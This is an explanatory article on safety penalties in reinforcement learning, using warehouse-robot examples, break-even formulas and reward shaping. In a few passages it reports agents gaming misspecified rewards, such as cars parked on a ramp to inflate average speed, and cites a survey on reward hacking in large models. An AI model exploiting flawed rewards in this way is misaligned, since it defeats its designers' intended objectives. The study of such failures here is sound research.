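# Safety penalties in reinforcement learning and policies that ignore danger

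## Reinforcement learning, penalties and two ways to fail

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and training steers it towards behaviour that earns the most reward over time. A human designer writes the rule that sets the reward. Many tasks include something the agent should avoid, such as a stairwell or the path of another car, and the obvious way to discourage this is to subtract reward whenever the agent goes there. Such a safety penalty often works, but sometimes the trained agent goes through the hazard anyway and incurs the penalty, and sometimes it gives up the task altogether. Either failure can come from the reward or from the training.

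### A robot with two routes

Suppose a delivery robot stands at a fork in a warehouse. The short route reaches the goal in three moves but runs beside a chemical spill. On the second move, the robot skids into the spill half the time, though this does not stop it. The long route takes seven moves and avoids the spill. The designer sets a reward of 10 for reaching the goal.

The *state* is the information that determines what can happen next, here the robot's position. An *action* is a move. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, or a probability for each available action. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

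$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the *discount factor*. According to Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, it keeps the sum finite when a task has no end and favours reaching a goal sooner. We can also interpret it as a chance of $1-\gamma$ that the task ends at the next step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, reaching the goal is worth $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$ by the short route and $0.9^6 \times 10 \approx 5.3$ by the long route. The short route therefore leads by about 2.8 before the spill is taken into account.

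The *value* of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows the policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy gives a higher value. The table shows the value of the fork under three policies, for different penalties per skid.

| Penalty per skid | Short route | Long route | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1 | 5.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 5.3 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 0 |
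| 20 | −0.9 | 5.3 | 0 |

A skid happens half the time, on the second move, so a penalty of 10 lowers the expected return by $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 10 = 4.5$. The long route becomes better at some penalty between 2 and 10, which we calculate in the next section.

### How an actor-critic algorithm learns

The robot does not have this table and must learn its contents by driving around. Most of the algorithms below are actor-critic algorithms, which train a policy, called the *actor*, together with a running estimate of value, called the *critic*. Both are usually neural networks.

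In the simplest version the actor picks an action in state $s$, the environment returns a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$, and the algorithm computes how far the result departed from the critic's estimate:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

If $\delta$ is positive, the action turned out better than the critic had estimated. The algorithm then raises the critic's estimate for $s$ and makes the actor more likely to repeat the action there. If $\delta$ is negative, it does the reverse. If the critic is accurate, the average of $\delta$ over many tries equals the *advantage* of the action, which is the return from taking that action first and following the policy afterwards, minus the return from following the policy throughout.

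If the penalty is 10 and the robot has not yet skidded, the critic values the cell beside the spill at 9, since the goal's 10 is one discounted step further on. When the robot first skids, the reward is −10, the next cell is still worth 10, and $\delta = -10 + 9 - 9 = -10$. After many passes, some wet and some dry, the critic's estimate for the cell beside the spill settles near 4. The penalty then fully reaches the fork, where the robot can still avoid the spill. If the actor still takes each route half the time, the fork is worth about 4.5, the short route has an advantage of about −0.9 and the long route +0.9, and training shifts the actor towards the long route. With a penalty of 2 the signs swap, and the same procedure, working equally well, shifts the actor towards the short route past the spill.

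An algorithm can carry the penalty back several cells at once by adding up several real rewards before it uses the critic's estimate, or by waiting for the whole return. Murphy explains that using more real rewards reduces the bias from the critic's errors but adds noise. Full returns are correct on average but vary widely. In the warehouse, with a penalty of 10, a single trip along the short route returns either 8.1 or −0.9, so half the trips look better than the safe route's 5.3.

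### On-policy and off-policy algorithms

*On-policy* algorithms learn from actions that the current policy has just chosen, so they need fresh experience as the policy changes. *Off-policy* algorithms can also learn from actions that another policy chose, typically an earlier version of the agent whose experience is stored in a replay buffer. Reusing old experience usually reduces the amount of new driving needed.

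Three of the algorithms that recur below are on-policy:

- **A2C** (advantage actor-critic) is close to the procedure just described. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2020), a survey, presents it as the synchronous form of an older algorithm, A3C: several copies of the agent gather experience in parallel, and A2C waits for all of them before it updates.
- **TRPO** (trust region policy optimization) limits each update so that the new policy's action probabilities stay, on average, close to the old ones.
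- **PPO** (proximal policy optimization) simplifies TRPO. It compares the new probability of an action with the old one, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band around 1.

The other three are off-policy:

- **DDPG** (deep deterministic policy gradient) suits continuous actions such as a steering angle. Its critic rates state and action together, and its actor outputs a single action per state, which training nudges in whichever direction raises the critic's rating. Exploration comes from random noise on top.
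- **TD3** (twin delayed DDPG) trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because a single critic tends to overrate actions. It also adds noise to the actions inside the critic's learning target and updates the actor less often.
- **SAC** (soft actor-critic) keeps a random policy and pays a bonus for randomness, or entropy. It too takes the lower of two critics.

The on-policy/off-policy distinction can change which route an algorithm rates as best. This is clearest in two older algorithms without a separate actor, on-policy SARSA and off-policy Q-learning. Baeldung, a computer science site, describes a grid problem from Sutton and Barto's standard textbook in which each step carries a penalty of 1, stepping off a cliff carries a penalty of 100, and the shortest path runs along the edge. SARSA rates the edge as riskier than Q-learning does because its estimates include random exploratory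 steps, which sometimes go off the cliff.

*13.7 On-Policy Learning*, a section of an online AI textbook, measures the effect in another small problem. From the start state, Q-learning estimates a value of 23.28 for going up and 19.48 for going right. With 10% random actions, SARSA's estimate is still slightly higher for going up, at 13.95 against 13.04. With 20% random actions, going right has the higher estimate, at 9.27 against 7.90. The rewards are the same in all three cases, but the cases differ in how often the agent stumbles into danger by accident and whether the estimate counts those accidents. DDPG resembles Q-learning here, since its critic evaluates the actor's choices without the exploration noise. SAC is also off-policy, but it differs from Q-learning here because its critic averages over the random policy itself. A later section explains how each algorithm can misjudge a penalty.

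### Penalties, costs and the policies that disappoint

A *fixed penalty* is a negative reward, set before training, that the agent receives when it enters a hazard. A *cost* is a signal of harm that is separate from the reward. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, presents a set of simulated robot tasks that use one function to score the task and others to count harm. An agent trained only to maximize reward does not learn from the cost. Researchers can use the cost to measure harm or to constrain training, for example by setting a ceiling on the expected total cost. A designer who subtracts a weighted cost from the reward turns it into a fixed penalty.

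A *hazard-ignoring policy* behaves much as it would if the hazard carried no penalty. Researchers can check for this by training a second agent with the penalty set to zero and comparing the two. An *inactive policy* avoids hazards by giving up the task, like a robot that never leaves the fork. Measuring only safety cost can miss the inactive robot, whose cost is zero, and measuring only task performance can miss the hazard-ignoring one, which delivers on time.

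Ray and colleagues write that the agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small, and may fail to learn anything if it is too severe. They add that a designer cannot check before training which penalty weight will produce the desired level of safety. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement that accompanied their work, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough and the fine never changes, the car may earn the most by driving recklessly.

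People often call such policies degenerate, a word that expresses the designer's judgement of the behaviour. With a penalty of 2, the policy of skirting the spill has a value of 7.2, and no other policy available to the robot earns more of the reward it was given. The designer may object, but only because of a preference that the reward doesn't include. If the spill is clean water, the designer may not object at all. Inactivity isn't always a failure either. If a fallen shelf blocks the long route while the penalty is 20, the robot gets its best return by staying where it is, and many warehouse managers would want it to stay there.

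### Optimum failure and learning failure

There are two reasons a trained agent might keep running through a hazard that its designer wanted it to avoid. In an *optimum failure*, the reward as written makes the dangerous policy the best one. In a *learning failure*, the reward favours the safe policy, but the algorithm does not find it. If the robot keeps taking the short route, that is an optimum failure at a penalty of 2 and a learning failure at a penalty of 10.

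Murphy similarly distinguishes rewards that are misspecified from rewards that are correct but hard to optimise, for instance because the agent almost never receives feedback. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines a misspecified reward as one that fails to preserve the order in which the true objective ranks outcomes. This closely fits the warehouse example. The designer ranks the long route above the short one, but a penalty of 2, although it has the right sign, still leaves the short route ranked higher.

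The skid looks the same in both failures, but someone can tell them apart by comparing returns. They steer the robot along the long route by hand and add up the rewards, using the same discount factor as in training. If the total exceeds the trained policy's average return, the algorithm missed a better policy, and this is a learning failure. If the total is lower, optimum failure is more likely, though a safe route that nobody tried might still earn a higher return.

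The distinction matters because the two failures need different remedies. A better optimiser (a larger network, longer training or more thorough exploration) may cure a learning failure, because it is more likely to find the long route and rate it correctly. Under an optimum failure, the same improvement makes the robot take the short route more reliably.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how stronger optimisation affects agents trained on flawed rewards. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks, trained agents on them, and scored the agents on the reward they had intended. The intended reward fell in five of the nine cases, and larger networks often did better on the flawed reward while doing worse on the intended one. In the highway task, the flawed reward was based on average speed and the intended one on commuting time.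 Small networks learned to merge a car from the ramp into traffic. Larger ones parked it on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway did not have to slow down. This inactive policy exposed a flaw in the reward that the smaller networks' behaviour had not revealed.

Too small a penalty does not always do damage. It is a case of giving the parts of a reward the wrong weights, a flaw in four of the nine rewards studied by Pan and colleagues. They list a fall in the intended reward for only one of the four, a traffic task that penalised lane changes too lightly. In another, an Atari game, the flawed and intended rewards rose together early on, but longer training eventually did harm. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds this pattern of gain and then loss with high probability across a wide range of environments and flawed rewards. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a benchmark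 for unintended side effects, shows a milder version. Early training cut side effects by 30–50% as the agents learned to concentrate on their goals, but further gains in performance did not make them any safer.

Raising the penalty is the natural response to an optimum failure, and in the warehouse example, raising it from 2 to 10 is enough. But it can backfire when the problem is a learning failure. Suppose the penalty is already 10 and the robot keeps taking the short route because it has never completed the long one. Doubling the penalty lowers the short route's value to −0.9. Standing still, with a value of 0, is now the best policy the robot has tried, so training will favour it even though the long, dry route is worth 5.3.

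## How large a penalty must be before avoiding danger pays

At the warehouse fork, the short route leads by about 2.8 before the spill is taken into account, and a penalty of $p$ per skid reduces that lead by $0.45p$. The two routes are therefore equally good at a *break-even penalty* of about 6.2. The best policy takes the short route past the spill when the penalty is below this value and the long route when it is above.

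### The break-even formula

Let $V_d$ and $V_s$ be the expected task returns of the dangerous and the safe course, without the penalty, and let $q_d$ and $q_s$ be their probabilities of a hit. The two courses break even when $V_d - q_d\,p = V_s - q_s\,p$, which gives

$$p^* = \frac{V_d - V_s}{q_d - q_s}$$

The break-even penalty is the extra task return of the dangerous course divided by its extra probability of harm. If the agent can be hit more than once, the expected number of hits replaces the probability.

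In a second example, without discounting, reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and each step gives −0.5. The long route is safe and takes 10 steps, so it returns 5. The short route takes 4 steps and returns 8 before any penalty, but it has a 0.2 chance of a hit. If the agent continues to the goal after a hit, the break-even penalty is $3/0.2 = 15$.

If the chance of a hit is only 0.02, the extra return is still 3, but the break-even penalty rises to 150 because the agent incurs the penalty a tenth as often. A designer who believes the risk is 0.2 might set the penalty at 20, somewhat above the break-even of 15 for that risk. If the risk is really 0.02, the short route has an expected return of 7.6 and the agent will take it. This may not be a mistake, depending on how much harm a hit does. A penalty of 150 makes one hit as bad as losing the goal reward fifteen times, which is far too low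 if the agent hits a child but rather high if it only scuffs a wheel.

The numerator contains only the difference between the two routes' returns. Raising the goal reward to 20 adds 10 to both returns, so the break-even penalty stays at 15. Raising the step cost to 1 changes the returns to 0 and 6, which doubles the break-even penalty to 30. A designer who raises the step cost to make an agent finish faster can therefore make an adequate safety penalty too small.

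The long route may carry some risk too. If that risk is 0.05, the short route's extra risk falls to 0.15 and the break-even penalty rises to 20. If the agent can also decline the job for a return of 0, declining is best once $0.05p$ exceeds 5, which happens when the penalty is above 100. The long route is then the best choice only for penalties between 20 and 100.

Sometimes no fixed penalty makes the long route optimal. Suppose the long route has a risk of 0.15. The short route now beats it at every penalty below 60, but declining the job beats both routes at every penalty above 40. As the designer raises the penalty past 40, the best policy switches from the short route, which is the more dangerous one, directly to declining the job.

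### When a hit ends the episode

In many tasks a crash stops the episode. Suppose that in the two-route example a hit comes on the second step and ends everything. The agent has then spent 1 in step costs and never reaches the goal, so the short route is worth

$$0.8 \times 8 + 0.2 \times (-1 - p) = 6.2 - 0.2p$$

This equals 5 when $p$ is 6. Ending the episode lowers the return from 8 to −1, which acts as a built-in penalty of 9, so the designer only has to add the remaining 6.

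| Chance of a hit | Episode continues | Hit ends the episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 150 | 141 |

The built-in penalty is 9 in both rows. This is most of the penalty needed to make the agent avoid danger when hits are common, but very little of it when they are rare. The size of the goal reward also matters now, since the agent forfeits it when a hit ends the episode. With a goal reward of 20, the agent loses 19 from such a hit and prefers the long route without any added penalty.

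However, step costs can make the agent's future return negative, and a fatal hazard then lets it avoid further step costs. With a penalty of 6, walking into a hazard two steps away returns −7, while walking to a goal 40 steps away returns −10. The agent's best policy is therefore to end the episode in the hazard, which is an optimum failure.

The same arithmetic can make learning fail. Suppose the goal is nearby but the agent has not found it yet, and wanders until the episode times out at 100 steps, for a return of −50. Unless the penalty exceeds 49, entering the hazard gives a higher return than anything else the agent has tried. A later section does the same calculation for published driving rewards.

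### Harm that arrives late

Discounting shrinks distant penalties. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty 100 steps away is multiplied by $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. If the short route's extra return of 3 arrived immediately and the 0.2 chance of a hit came 100 steps later, the break-even penalty would rise from 15 to about 41. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it would rise to about 565,000.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, derive a general threshold for systems without randomness. They start from the observation that an agent can be doomed before it fails. A car that is heading for a wall too fast to stop has not crashed yet, but nothing it does can prevent the crash. The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which the agent can still avoid failure for ever. Suppose that an agent outside the kernel always fails within $T$ steps. Then every optimal policy that starts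 inside the kernel is safe if the penalty exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\Delta}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right]$$

$R_U$ is the highest reward per step outside the kernel, so the first term in the brackets is the most that an agent can still collect once it can no longer avoid harm. $\Delta$ is the largest amount by which the reward for a step that leaves the kernel, or is taken outside it, can exceed the reward for a step that stays inside. $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value that the best safe policy has anywhere in the kernel. The bracketed expression is therefore a worst-case version of the extra return from the dangerous course. The denominator contains no probability because, in a system without randomness, the harm is certain and only its delay weakens the penalty.

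For task rewards between 0 and 1 per step, and a worst safe value of 0, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Discount factor | Failure within 10 steps | Failure within 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 13 | 177 |
| 0.9 | 23 | 418,000 |

These penalties are sufficient, but a smaller one may be enough in a particular task. *Safe Value Functions* notes that the exact minimum is often impossible to compute. Still, a designer who has no model of the system can learn from the pattern to worry about short-sighted agents in tasks where disasters unfold slowly.

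*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) reaches a similar result with a different kind of penalty. Here an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives $-C$ at every step from then on. An unsafe action leads to such a state within $H$ steps. At best, the agent collects the highest reward $r_{\max}$ until then, whereas a safe action guarantees at least the lowest reward $r_{\min}$ for ever. Comparing the two returns shows that safe actions are better whenever

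$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 100$, the penalty $C$ must exceed 1.73 per step. A penalty of 1.73 applied at every step forever has a discounted total of 173, close to the 177 in the table.

In theory, a penalty larger than the threshold does no harm. A policy that never fails never incurs the penalty, so the long route in the two-route example returns 5 whether the penalty is 16 or 16,000. Massiani and colleagues prove this in general for their setting, but they warn that an arbitrarily large penalty may cause poor exploration or numerical trouble when an algorithm has to approximate the values. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. The result holds only if some policy carries no risk, and the example with the closed window had no such policy.

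A fixed penalty cannot reliably produce a policy that takes some risk but not too much. Suppose a designer accepts a 0.1 chance of a hit. The agent could then take the short route half the time, for an average return of 6.5 before penalties. But it does better by always taking the short route if the penalty is below 15, and by never taking it if the penalty is above 15. At exactly 15, every mixture of the two routes returns 5, so the agent has no reason to choose the one the designer wants. Massiani and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which the only penalty that makes the desired policy optimal also makes a policy that is certain to fail optimal.

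### One penalty for every task

All of these thresholds depend on the task's rewards. A designer using one robot for many tasks might prefer a single penalty that works for all of them. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) defines the *Minmax penalty* as the smallest penalty for unsafe states that makes optimal policies safe regardless of the task rewards. A policy counts as safe if it reaches unsafe states with the lowest possible probability. Entering an unsafe state ends the episode, and the penalty replaces the ordinary reward for that step.

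The group first published an exact formula for this penalty, in 2023. It uses two properties of the environment. The *diameter* $D$ is the expected number of steps in the longest trip to an end state, whether safe or unsafe. The *controllability* $C$ is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the probability of ending safely. If task rewards lie between $R_{\text{MIN}}$ and $R_{\text{MAX}}$, the formula puts the reward for entering an unsafe state at

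$$\bar{R}_{\text{MIN}} = \min\left(R_{\text{MIN}},\ (R_{\text{MIN}} - R_{\text{MAX}})\,\frac{D}{C}\right)$$

The standard illustration is a *chain-walk*, a small environment with a few states in a row. Suppose task rewards lie between −1 and 0, moves always work as intended, and the longest trip takes two moves. Then $D = 2$, $C = 1$ and the formula gives −2. To check this, suppose every move has a reward of −1, the safe goal is two moves away, and the unsafe state is one move away. Walking to the goal returns −2 and entering the unsafe state returns the penalty, so the two returns are equal when the penalty is −2.

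The proof in effect uses the break-even formula with the largest possible extra return divided by the smallest possible extra risk. Suppose that the optimal policy is not the safest one available. Switching to the safest policy would then raise the probability of ending safely by at least $C$, which would reduce the expected penalty by at least $C$ times the size of the penalty. The switch might also lose some task reward, but at most $(R_{\text{MAX}} - R_{\text{MIN}})D$, because every policy's total task reward is between $R_{\text{MIN}}D$ and $R_{\text{MAX}}D$. If the penalty is larger than this maximum loss divided by $C$, the switch would increase the expected return, so the original policy can't have been optimal.

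### Problems with the exact formula

A penalty that must cover the worst case for every task will be far too large for most of them. In the two-route example with a fatal hit, rewards run from −0.5 for an ordinary step to 9.5 for the step that reaches the goal. If the two routes are the only policies, $D = 10$ and $C = 0.2$, and the formula gives −500. The true break-even point is −6.5. (It was 6 above, when the agent paid the step cost as well as the penalty.)

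Part of this gap arises because the penalty must work for every task. Within the permitted range, the rewards that most favor the short route would be 9.5 for each of its steps and −0.5 for each step of the long route. The short route would then be worth $32.3 - 0.2p$ and the long route −5, so the break-even penalty would be 186.5. That is the real Minmax penalty for this small world, and the formula gives a value almost three times as large.

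A threshold higher than necessary still supports the claim that a large enough penalty produces safe policies. But it makes the second half of the 2023 theorem false, because that half held that any weaker penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe for all task rewards. With the original rewards, a penalty of 10 rather than 500 already lowers the value of the short route to 4.3, so the agent takes the long route, which is worth 5. In a simpler counterexample, the safe goal is both nearer and more rewarding than the hazard, so the optimal policy goes to the goal with no penalty at all. The proof of the second half reuses the worst-case bounds from the first, which can show that a penalty is large enough but not that a smaller one is too small.

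The definition of $C$ also fails when two different policies are equally safe, for instance because two dry corridors lead to the same goal. The smallest difference in safety between policies is then zero, and the formula gives an infinite penalty. One fix is to count only differences above zero. Even then, a policy that takes the dangerous route once in a million trips differs from the safe policy by a tiny amount, so the definition must also exclude policies that choose at random. In a finite environment, excluding them doesn't lower the best achievable return, because some optimal policy is always deterministic.

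The first half of the theorem also needs care. Its proof assumes that no policy can return more than one that earns $R_{\text{MAX}}$ at every step of the longest trip. This is false if every reward is negative, because a shorter trip can then return more. Suppose that every move in the chain-walk has a reward of exactly −1. $R_{\text{MIN}}$ and $R_{\text{MAX}}$ are then equal, and the formula gives −1, so a penalty of 1.5 should be enough. But walking to the goal returns −2 and entering the hazard returns −1.5, so the agent enters the hazard to end the trip early. The bound works if the permitted range of rewards includes zero, as in the earlier version of the example.

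The proof also considers only policies that eventually reach an end state. Without step costs, an agent may do better by standing still forever. Suppose the reward for reaching the goal is 10 and even the safest route has a 0.05 chance of a fatal hit. A penalty of 500 then gives that route an expected return of −15.5, so the best policy is to stand still, which returns 0. The theorem guarantees the lowest possible probability of harm, which this agent achieves, but it does not guarantee that the agent reaches the goal.

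In their 2024 version, Nangue Tasse and colleagues replaced the exact formula with a lower and an upper bound on the Minmax penalty, both of which depend on diameter and controllability. This much more modest result fits the two-route example, where −186.5 lies well above the −500 from the old formula. They also prove that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for every environment.

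### Estimating the penalty during training

The accompanying algorithm, from *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), sets the penalty without the formula. The agent tracks the lowest and highest state values it has estimated, and whenever it enters an unsafe state, it receives the difference between them as a penalty. The penalty changes as the agent updates its values in the ordinary way. The method works with any reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates values, and it adds no setting for the designer to tune.

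The gap between the values reasonably approximates $(R_{\text{MAX}} - R_{\text{MIN}})D$, the most task reward that could be at stake. However, the rule does not divide by $C$, which matters when harm is unlikely. In the two-route example with a fatal hit, if the agent's values are accurate, the highest is 9.5, next to the goal, and the lowest is 5.5, one step along the long route. The penalty is therefore 4, but the agent needs a penalty of 6.5 to prefer the long route at a risk of 0.2, and 141.5 at a risk of 0.02. If the agent's estimates start at zero and the record includes those zeros, the penalty becomes 9.5, which is enough at a risk of 0.2 but far too small at 0.02.

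Hits increase the penalty by lowering the values of states near the hazard, which widens the gap. If the values are accurate, this effect is proportional to the chance of a hit, so it is weakest for rare harms, which require the largest penalty. But learned values are noisy, and a few unlucky hits may push the recorded minimum well below its true level, so the penalty could be larger in practice than in this calculation. The algorithm produced safe policies in the simulated control tasks described in later sections.

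### Penalties and the scale of the cost

A designer who measures harm separately from reward has to choose a weight for it, and the right weight depends on the units of harm. In the two-route example, the break-even weight is 15 if each hit counts as 1, and 0.15 if each hit counts as a repair bill of 100.

The shape of the penalty matters too. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) train agents to visit as wide a range of states and actions as possible while keeping within a limit on cost. They penalise only the part of the expected cost that exceeds the limit. One of the two penalties they analyse, the *exact penalty*, grows in proportion to the excess. It works if its weight is larger than the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much extra return the agent could gain per unit of additional permitted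 cost. In the two-route example, raising the permitted chance of a hit by 0.01 lets the agent take the short route more often and gain another 0.15, so the multiplier is 15, the same as the break-even penalty. A fixed penalty per hit is an exact penalty with a limit of zero, which is why a finite value can be enough.

A *quadratic penalty* grows with the square of the excess, so it is very weak just above the limit. Suppose that the limit on the chance of a hit is 0.1 and the agent mixes the two routes to reach a chance of $h$. Its penalised return is

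$$5 + 15h - \beta\,(h - 0.1)^2$$

for any $h$ above the limit, where $\beta$ is the weight. The best choice overshoots the limit by $7.5/\beta$. Keeping the excess to 0.01 takes a weight of 750, and keeping it to 0.001 takes 7,500. Wolf and colleagues prove that a weight of this order, inversely proportional to the permitted error, is sufficient in their more general setting. *CSPO* (2026) makes the wider point that smooth penalties typically match the original constraint exactly only as the weight tends to infinity. It adds that large weights can make the training signal noisier and the agent too cautious.

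The harm from setting the penalty too high varies between experiments. In a grid world with holes in the ice, Wolf and colleagues raised the penalty weight from 0.005 to 100, and the time to convergence rose from 2,200 to 10,000 epochs. Once the weight was large enough to enforce the limit, further increases mainly slowed training and hardly changed the final policy.

*BSO* (2026) found a narrower range of effective penalties when training a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to be both helpful and harmless. It tested eight safety penalties from 5 to 50. The smallest barely improved harmlessness, 30 gave the best balance, and results deteriorated from 40 upwards. *BSO* attributes the decline to the penalty becoming so strong relative to the preference signal that it overwhelmed the reward for helpfulness.

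## What reward shaping can and cannot change

A designer who fears that a larger penalty will stall the agent can instead use *reward shaping*, which adds smaller rewards along the way to guide learning or speed it up. The agent might earn them for each step towards the goal or for keeping its distance from obstacles. One kind of shaping provably leaves the best policy unchanged. It can help an agent find a safe route that already has a higher return than the dangerous one, but if the dangerous route has the higher return, this shaping won't change that. Other kinds do change the best policy, sometimes in ways the designer did not want.

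### Potential-based shaping

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts an unintended result from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998). Their simulated bicycle received a reward for riding towards its goal and no penalty for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles and collect the reward on every lap.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such accidents to the form of the shaping reward. In their method the designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which is higher for more promising states. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the extra reward

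$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Without discounting, a bicycle that rides in a circle now loses on the way out exactly what it gained on the way in.

Ng and colleagues prove that adding $F$ never changes which policies are optimal, and that no other form of shaping guarantees this without any knowledge of the environment or the task reward. For a particular task, other changes to the reward can also preserve its optimal policies, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes that do. In the two-route example, where the break-even penalty is 15, raising the penalty from 20 to 30 is not potential-based, but the long route stays optimal.

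### Why the extra rewards cancel

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the shaping rewards over a trip through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential in the middle of the trip appears twice with the same discount, added when the agent enters the state and subtracted when it leaves, so the two terms cancel. The starting term $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for every policy because the agent has not acted yet. But the agent's choices affect where and when the trip ends, so $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ can change the best policy. Grześ concludes that the potential must be zero in the state where the trip ends.

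His counterexample has two end states. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, entering the worthless state yields $1000\gamma$ and entering the good one yields $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent prefers the worthless state whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.1. Grześ had earlier suggested dropping the shaping reward on the final move, but the potentials of the states just before the end can still cause the same distortion. The condition also applies when a time limit stops the episode, so the state the agent is in at that moment needs a potential of zero, though it can keep its usual potential in other episodes.

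The theorem requires the potential to be zero when an episode ends. Designers can easily break this condition when the hazard itself ends the episode, because a crash seems to deserve the lowest potential. Suppose the designer gives the crash state a potential of −100 and leaves it there when the episode ends. The agent then loses 100, discounted, and never gets it back. This acts as a fixed penalty for crashing, so it can change which policy is optimal. If the designer sets the final potential to zero, crashing gives back all the reward the agent lost by approaching the hazard.

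### A warning that leaves the break-even penalty alone

Suppose there is no discounting and the penalty in the two-route example is 10, which is too small to make the agent take the long route. The designer adds a potential of −50 in the cell beside the hazard, −5 at the fork and 0 everywhere else.

| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Return without shaping | 6 | 5 |
| Shaping on leaving the fork | −45 | +5 |
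| Shaping on leaving the cell beside the hazard | +50 | – |
| Return with shaping | 11 | 10 |

Both returns rise by 5, and the short route's return is still higher by 1. A potential of −5,000 beside the hazard would produce the same totals. A penalty below break-even therefore stays below break-even however low the potential is near the hazard, so potential-based shaping cannot fix an optimum failure.

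Reward shaping can fix a learning failure. In the warehouse, where the discount factor is 0.9 and the penalty is 10, the robot's first move towards the spill earns no immediate reward, and the critic needs many passes to learn that this move is a mistake. Ng and colleagues suggested using each state's optimal value as its potential. If the robot cannot turn back, those values are 5.3 at the fork, 5.9 in the first cell of the long route and 4 beside the spill. With shaping, the first move along the long route earns $0.9 \times 5.9 - 5.3 = 0$, and the first move towards the spill earns $0.9 \times 4 - 5.3 = -1.7$. The robot can therefore learn which move is better by trying each once.

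With a penalty of 2, using the optimal values as the potential makes the robot learn the dangerous route past the spill faster. Those values are now 7.2 at the fork and 8 beside the spill, so the move towards the spill earns a shaped reward of 0, while the move along the long route earns −1.9.

In practice, the designer doesn't have the optimal values, because the agent is still trying to learn them. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) points out this circularity and instead uses the agent's current value estimates as the potential.

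Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner that receives the shaping reward makes the same updates as one that receives no shaping but starts with the potential added to its value estimates. A warning about a hazard thus amounts to initial pessimism, which experience can correct. Shaping can therefore hide an optimum failure for a while. If the pessimism is strong and training is short, the agent may still be avoiding the hazard when training stops, even though the reward favours the dangerous route and longer training would bring the agent back to the hazard.

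### Penalties for coming close

A plain penalty for being near an obstacle works differently, because the agent doesn't get it back on leaving. Haque, Sutjipto and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-aware Skill Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments*, used one to train a robot arm with SAC. The arm had to push a moving cube, or lift a bar off a conveyor belt, without touching moving obstacles. At each step they measure the distance $d(x_i)$ from several points $x_i$ on the arm's tool to the nearest obstacle and add

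$$r_{\text{dist}} = -\beta\sum_i \frac{\mathbf{1}\left[d(x_i) < d_{\min}\right]}{d(x_i) + \epsilon}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 inside the safety margin $d_{\min}$ and 0 outside it, $\beta$ scales the penalty, and $\epsilon$ keeps it finite at contact, where it reaches its maximum of $\beta/\epsilon$ per point per step. For example, with $\beta = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and a margin of 0.1 metres, the penalty is 0 for a point 11 cm from an obstacle, about 9 just inside the margin, about 17 at 5 cm, and 100 at contact.

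Unlike potential-based shaping, a distance penalty can change which policy is optimal, so it can fix an optimum failure. If the short route in the two-route example incurs 2 in distance penalties and the long route none, the break-even penalty for a hit falls from 15 to 5. If the short route incurs more than 3, the long route is best even without a penalty for hits.

The distance term penalizes closeness even where there is no danger. Suppose the long route is safe but leads through a narrow doorway, which adds 6 in distance penalties and lowers its return to −1. Before the designer added the distance term, a penalty of 20 per hit was enough to make the agent take the long route. Now the short route returns 2, so the agent goes back to the hazard. If the designer then raises the penalty above 30, declining the job becomes the best policy. In a roomier building, the agent might only make a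 needless detour.

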